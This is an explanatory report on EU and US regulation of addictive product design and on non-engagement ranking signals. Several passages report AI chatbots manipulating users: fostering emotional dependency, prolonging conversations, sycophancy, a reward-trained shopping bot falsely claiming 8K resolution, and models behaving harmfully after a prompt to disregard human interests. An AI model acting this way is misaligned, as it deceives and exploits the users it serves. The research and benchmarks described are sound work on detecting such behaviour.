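The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their products create. On February 6, 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the act against such platforms, reached the preliminary view that TikTok had failed in both duties. Because these duties concern risk, the Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok harmed any particular user.

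The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations as addictive features. The Commission thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night. It also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok's own tests of its time limit for teenagers had found little effect.

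The Commission makes the charge that products set impulse against judgment, and applies it to adults as well as children. It says that a constant supply of new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode" and may reduce their self-control. The best experiments have not shown that scrolling weakens self-control, but TikTok has a duty to assess the risk whether or not that question is settled.

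The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommendations. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in *Addictive design on online platforms*, note that the Digital Services Act never uses the term "addictive design", so the case depends on broader provisions about users' health, the protection of minors and manipulative interfaces. TikTok can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or about €1.8 billion based on their estimate of TikTok's revenue. In late September 2026, Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, still described the finding as preliminary.

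### The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act

Two proposals from the European Commission would write the term "addictive design" into EU law. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, say the term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. Neither proposal is law yet, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can change or reject both.

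| | KIDS Act | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| Date of proposal | September 17, 2026 | November 11, 2026 |
| Whom it would protect | People under 18 | All consumers, with extra rules for minors |
| Which features count as addictive | Those intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors | Those designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use |
| What companies would have to do | Stop using them on minors | Let users switch them off |

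According to Galissaire, the features that the KIDS Act identifies for social media and video-sharing platforms include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications designed to pull minors back, rewards for posting, and mechanisms, such as streaks, that take away a benefit if users don't return regularly. Companies would have to treat every user as a minor until they established otherwise.

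The Digital Fairness Act would replace a consumer law from 2005. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the old rules date from a market that "pre-dated the data and attention economy". The new rules would also cover streaming services, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), so they could apply to Netflix's autoplay. Companies that break them could be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

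European consumer law protects people from unfair practices that lead them to make a "transactional decision", such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out that under Article 3(3), continuing to use a service would count as such a decision. They add that this writes down an interpretation that had already emerged under the old law. This short clause may matter more than the list of features. If a man opens a free app to watch one video and stays for 40 minutes, a regulator could argue that the company distorted a transactional decision even though he paid nothing, and the best evidence would be the company's own A/B tests.

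### Who has to flip the switch?

For adults, the Digital Fairness Act relies mostly on letting users turn such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves against practices that companies deliberately design and test. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), which had asked in February for the features to be off by default. The Commission considered and rejected that option, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tedious to refuse that people came to blame the law.

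She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. That figure overstates support because it excludes people who opposed any action. The Netflix experiment is better evidence for her side, because an off switch does little for people who chose to leave autoplay off only after researchers made them try it. If autoplay were off by default, those who wanted it back would have to turn it on once, which seems a smaller inconvenience.

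The think tank ITIF (2026) criticizes the proposal from the other direction. It calls "addictive design" a made-up category, since social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, and says that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The first point is correct, but the case against these features does not depend on addiction. The second is harder to answer, because "excessive" means nothing without a standard. Regulators could use the test Allcott and colleagues suggested and ask whether people choosing in advance would rather not have the feature. That test would usually exempt a novel that keeps someone up late.

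### Chatbots under the European proposals

Article 14 of the KIDS Act would cover both "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use, according to Roeingh (2026) in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* These chatbots would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. For adults, the Digital Fairness Act counts certain AI interactions among the features that can encourage compulsive use.

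Of these texts, Article 14 comes closest to the charge that a product substitutes for something people need. Roeingh doubts that companies can tell where attachment ends and dependency begins. A chatbot might remember that a girl was lonely yesterday, tell her it missed her and invite her to come back whenever she feels misunderstood. No single message would be clearly harmful, so a company would have to study weeks of conversation to find the problem. Roeingh adds that Article 14 does not expressly mention training, although training can produce this behavior. That omission may matter less than it seems, because a company required to prevent the behavior would have to change whatever caused it. The proposal would also require companies, except small firms, to monitor their chatbots after release.

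### American laws and lawsuits

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. New York requires companions to remind users of any age, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. California requires similar reminders, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. It also lets people sue over violations that injure them.

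These laws mainly address deception and danger. Legislators removed a requirement from an earlier version of SB 243 that companies keep their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. A reminder every three hours is unlikely to be an adequate substitute. Many users already know that their companion is software, and long before the first reminder is due, a chatbot can respond to a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say.

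In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies make money from engagement. It used a power to demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. If the agency publishes its findings, the public may learn how many companies train chatbots to prolong conversations, as Chai did.

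In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Kaley's lawyers relied on much the same distinction, which is even harder to draw for a chatbot because the company's own model generates the words. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether its design had caused the deaths.

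Character.AI's bankruptcy, announced in October 2026, is also not a legal finding against it. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In December the company announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform and that, if the court approved the sale, the buyer would also get users' data, except data from minors' accounts. A new owner may therefore acquire what adults confided to a character, a risk that both Zuboff's critics and her supporters can recognize.

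Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Like New Mexico's case against Meta, these suits mainly concern deception and harm. A suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, is closer to the charge of manufactured desire because it alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

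### Which charges the law has left out

Courts and legislators have mostly taken up the charge that products set users' impulses against their judgment, and mostly on behalf of minors. But the judgment they protect is seldom the child's own. Nobody asked what Kaley wanted on reflection when she was six, and the KIDS Act would forbid streaks even to a 16-year-old who sincerely likes them. Lawmakers can do this because most people accept that adults may overrule children. That reasoning does not apply to adults, which helps explain why the Digital Fairness Act offers them a switch instead of banning the features.

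These rules barely address the creation of wants, and a general ban on it would outlaw most advertising. The Digital Fairness Act would forbid influencers from directly urging children to buy things, but it would still let them make adults want products they hadn't wanted before.

The law has accepted Zuboff's charge only in part. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would restrict ads based on profiling when they target minors or use sensitive data. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment also included a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalized ads omits it. A company that inferred from someone's scrolling that they were lonely might still sell ads on that basis, unless a regulator could show that the company had broken the more general rules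 against manipulation.

None of these laws or cases depends on showing that a product has lastingly changed what its users want. The monitoring that the KIDS Act would require of chatbot companies might reveal such changes, but only if the companies measured what users wanted at the start.

The KIDS Act may also help with the collective trap, although the students who described it were in college. Under the act, children under 13 generally could not have their own social media accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 could have only limited accounts set up by a parent. Because these limits would apply to a whole class at once, a child who stayed off Instagram would miss less.

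## What could products optimize instead of engagement?

Engineers still need a way to choose between two posts or two replies, even if a law makes their company drop streaks or add an off switch. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sets out the options for feeds, based on a workshop with 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions.

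They point out that a company can "optimize" a measure at several levels: as a term in the ranking score, the test for launching a feature, a team's goal for the year or the goal of the whole company. Launch tests usually run for only one or two weeks, so a company could add user satisfaction to its ranking score and then drop it because a two-week test showed that people were spending less time.

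Few platforms would give up predicted engagement entirely. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016 onward, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In practice, most alternatives keep predicted engagement in the ranking score and add other terms to it.

### Asking people about posts

A platform can show a random sample of users a question about a post, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Few people answer, and nobody could answer for every post, so engineers train a model on the answers to predict what other users would say. The prediction then enters the score. In this invented example, *s* is the weight on the survey term:

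score = chance of a click + 5 × chance of a comment + *s* × chance of "worth my time"

| Post | Click | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score if *s* = 0 | Score if *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rant about cyclists | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| New bus timetable | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

The rant comes first without the survey term, and the timetable comes first whenever *s* is above 0.5.

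Real predictions are much less certain. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. A model that weak should keep its predictions close to the average, perhaps 0.48 for the rant and 0.52 for the timetable. The timetable would then come first only if *s* were above 5. Weak predictions can still improve a feed overall. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

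Users' answers also depend on how a question is worded. Workshop participants said people rarely give a post less than four out of five, which may be why YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also look for a question that will produce the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

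Products could also rank posts by whether people say they want more like them. The Twitter audit tried this and got a feed that was less angry but just as hostile toward the other side, so this method also gives people the attacks on opponents they ask for.

Platforms can also ask people how much they expect to like something before they choose it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied a prompt on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, that asked members how they would rate films they had not seen. Members ignored 98.8% of about three million prompts. In the 551 cases where a member made a guess and rated the film at least a day later, the guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.59 for the best systems the researchers trained. Adding the guess to all the software's other data cut its squared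 error by 26%.

Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and that no central authority can collect it all. Chen and colleagues think this applies to films, because a member may know that the trailer didn't interest them. Their sample covers only films that members went on to rate, so it provides little evidence about the films they skipped. The study also measures how much people like a film, but someone can correctly predict that they will enjoy a third episode and still regret staying up to watch it.

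### Scoring quality

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. It can come from paid raters, a trained model or a simple rule, such as marking down pages crowded with ads. The workshop participants often found that high-quality posts got less engagement, especially on politics and health, so adding quality to the ranking score usually reduces use somewhat at first.

Optimizing for quality may reduce engagement only at first. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, who mainly saw more clickbait and more pages full of ads as a result. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks. By three months, it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. In both cases, a two-week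 test would have shown higher engagement with the lower-quality feed.

The largest independent test is less encouraging. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They tried five methods, including adding news from credible sources and promoting posts that showed compassion and reasoning. On average, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Hostility between the parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations.

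These losses are small for a company, but users gained little. They reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a change to the phone apps might do more. Still, users did not clearly prefer the posts the researchers considered good.

### Learning from return visits

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions, but people also come back on impulse. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), who worked at Meta, propose a way to separate the two motives. They assume that each visit makes another more likely both through impulse, whose effect is strong but fades quickly, and through benefit, whose effect is weaker at first but lasts longer.

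In their simulations, impulse fades four times as fast as value. If time is in days, a visit that ended *t* days ago raises the rate of new visits by

4*a*·e^(−4*t*) + *b*·e^(−*t*)

where *a* is the average number of extra visits that impulse causes and *b* the number that value causes. Suppose a visit full of clickbait has *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, and a useful visit has the reverse.

| Rise in visits per day | Immediately | After one day | After two days |
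|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait visit | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Useful visit | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of visit lead to half an extra visit on average, so a company can't tell them apart by counting returns, but it can by looking at when people come back. The software estimates the short-lived and lasting effects on each user's returns and recommends the items with the strongest lasting effect.

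This worked well on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. But one test used about a million visits from a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that much data, so a real company would have to combine data from many people.

A more basic problem is that the method fails if impulse keeps users coming back for as long as value does. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model. Companion chatbots may produce this kind of lasting impulse. Zhang and colleagues reached 439 Character.AI users again after about a year. Of these, 331 were still using chatbots, and those who used them more had slightly lower well-being. The method would count this lasting use as value.

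### Giving users controls

Users can follow or block accounts, ask to see less of something, or switch to another feed. These choices change the ranking directly, but apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users on most platforms make any of them. The default matters far more. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

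Even choices that users rarely make can be informative. Facebook used clicks on the "X" that dismisses a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Using these predictions to rank posts raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3% and cut inflammatory viral posts by 8% to 10%. But some people report or block posts to bury their opponents' views, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

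A control is also useless if the company keeps resetting it. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* reports that a Dutch court called it a dark pattern when Meta switched users away from a feed they had chosen. Generative AI could let people describe the feed they want in their own words, but Cunningham and colleagues note that people who rarely tap a button may not write whole sentences.

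### Rating a chatbot's advice after the outcome

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer shows what the user thinks before acting on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on ratings given after the consequences. A simulated customer asked a chatbot about three products, such as televisions, and decided whether to buy one. A language model then simulated the outcome, for example by revealing whether the television had the resolution the customer needed. After this, a simulated rater compared the conversation with another one, and training made the chatbot more likely to give the preferred kind of answer.

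This removes the reward for raising false hopes, as long as the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot promised. When chatbots were trained on ordinary ratings, customer satisfaction rose while the real benefit to customers fell. One chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. They scored the benefit as −1 for a product that failed the shopper's requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

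| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots. OpenAI's tests of its sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar limitation because they relied on users' approval.

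The method suits shopping, because a television either has the right resolution or doesn't. But when a woman asks whether to apologize to her sister, the outcome may take months to emerge, and a simulation of it would be a guess. Simulated raters can also be too generous. According to UX Tigers, a website about user experience, even the best of 26 models missed 38.5% of the conversations that had gone badly for users. Hindsight ratings also would not reveal that a chatbot had changed what someone wants, because that person may be sincerely pleased with the result.

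### Asking for goals and suggesting breaks

A chatbot can ask what the user wants, such as comfort or a frank opinion, and the company can judge the answers by that goal. The MovieLens results suggest asking about the case at hand, since members' guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film itself. If the same is true of conversations, a permanent "candid" setting would be less useful than a question at the right moment. But a question also keeps the conversation going. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) notes that chatbots often end with questions offering several next steps. A question is more likely to be about the user's goal if the chatbot asks it before answering, and more likely to be a prompt to continue if it comes afterward.

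Reminders to take a break are easy to build because the software only has to measure how long someone has been using it. A company that adds them may still be optimizing for engagement. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user's interest as declining with long use and recommends breaks to keep long-term engagement high. To test whether a reminder serves users, a company could ask them at the start how long they want to stay and check whether the reminder brings their actual use closer to that time.

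### Testing chatbots for manipulation

Researchers outside the companies have begun to score chatbots on how they treat users. Companies can use these scores to guide training or to decide whether to release a model.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative behavior, and used three of those models to judge all the answers. The judges found dark patterns in 48% of the answers, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for the worst models. "User retention" appeared in 77% of the answers to prompts that tested for it. Despite its name, this category measures whether a chatbot fosters a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is, and not whether it prolongs the conversation. All 14 models are now old, and each prompt got a single reply.

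HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, tests whether models protect users' well-being and how easily an instruction can change that. ForkLog reported that 15 models behaved acceptably by default, but 10 of them acted harmfully after a simple prompt to disregard human interests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were among the few that did not. Many companies build products on other companies' models, so a model that protects users' well-being in one app may not do so in another with different instructions.

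Whole conversations are a better test than single answers of how chatbots hold users' attention. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 48,540 simulated conversations with ten recent models. In emotional conversations, the models avoided inviting the user to continue only 1.7% of the time. That is probably one conversation, since each behavior has six scenarios per model, or 60 conversations in all. A rate this low may mean the standard is too strict, since a friend who asks "Do you want to talk about it?" is also inviting someone to continue. The simulated users put the models under pressure, and the researchers warn that the scores do not show how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

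Any of these scores would become less informative once companies trained their models to do well on them. Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench for training, which could make models better, but someone would then need to write new prompts to check whether it had. Surveys, quality scores and return visits would also become less informative once software optimized for them, because optimizing a stand-in for what people want will also raise it in ways that don't give people what they want.

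### Who pays, and for what?

Better measures can cost money, at least at first. If Meta's revenue were proportional to the number of posts people see, the 0.4% that Facebook gained in a month by dropping quality terms would now be worth about $84 million a month in advertising. If the team that made the change had already collected its bonus, it would not bear the loss that came two years later.

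The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that platforms need surveys and other data besides engagement to learn what users value in the long run. It also calls on them to disclose the weights in their rankings and the measures they use to judge product teams. Platforms would have to run experiments that keep some users free of design changes for at least 12 months, publish the results and submit to independent audits. These experiments would reveal slow gains like YouTube's, and slow harms too if the company measured them. They would not help if treating users well permanently lowered revenue, in which case a company might need its rivals to face the same rule.

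Subscriptions, which critics of advertising often recommend instead, can also reward companies for increasing engagement. Suppose a chatbot company charges $20 a month and 5% of its customers cancel each month. The average customer stays for 20 months and pays $400. The company then adds a feature that people find hard to leave alone. Cancellations fall to 4%, so the average customer stays for 25 months and pays $500. If the feature also leads each customer to send 100 extra messages a month, at one cent each, the messages cost the company $25 over the 25 months, and it earns $75 more per customer than before.

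Subscriptions therefore change the incentive without removing it. The change is often for the better, because people have a reason to cancel a product that does little for them. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* presents a theoretical model in which better recommendations raise engagement on a service like Netflix by leading people to titles that suit them, which benefits both the company and its customers. But under a flat fee, the most profitable customers are those who pay and hardly use the product, so the company has a reason to make canceling difficult. Kran and colleagues, who based their categories mainly on the incentives of subscription chatbots, suggest that models built to sell subscriptions may shame people who decline. Companies that charge by the amount of text have a reason to prefer long answers.

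Renewals are least reliable as a measure of benefit to users for companion chatbots, because a man who renews only because he cannot face losing his chatbot pays the same as one whose chatbot is helping him learn Spanish. To tell these cases apart, a company could ask people some months after they canceled whether they were glad they had left.
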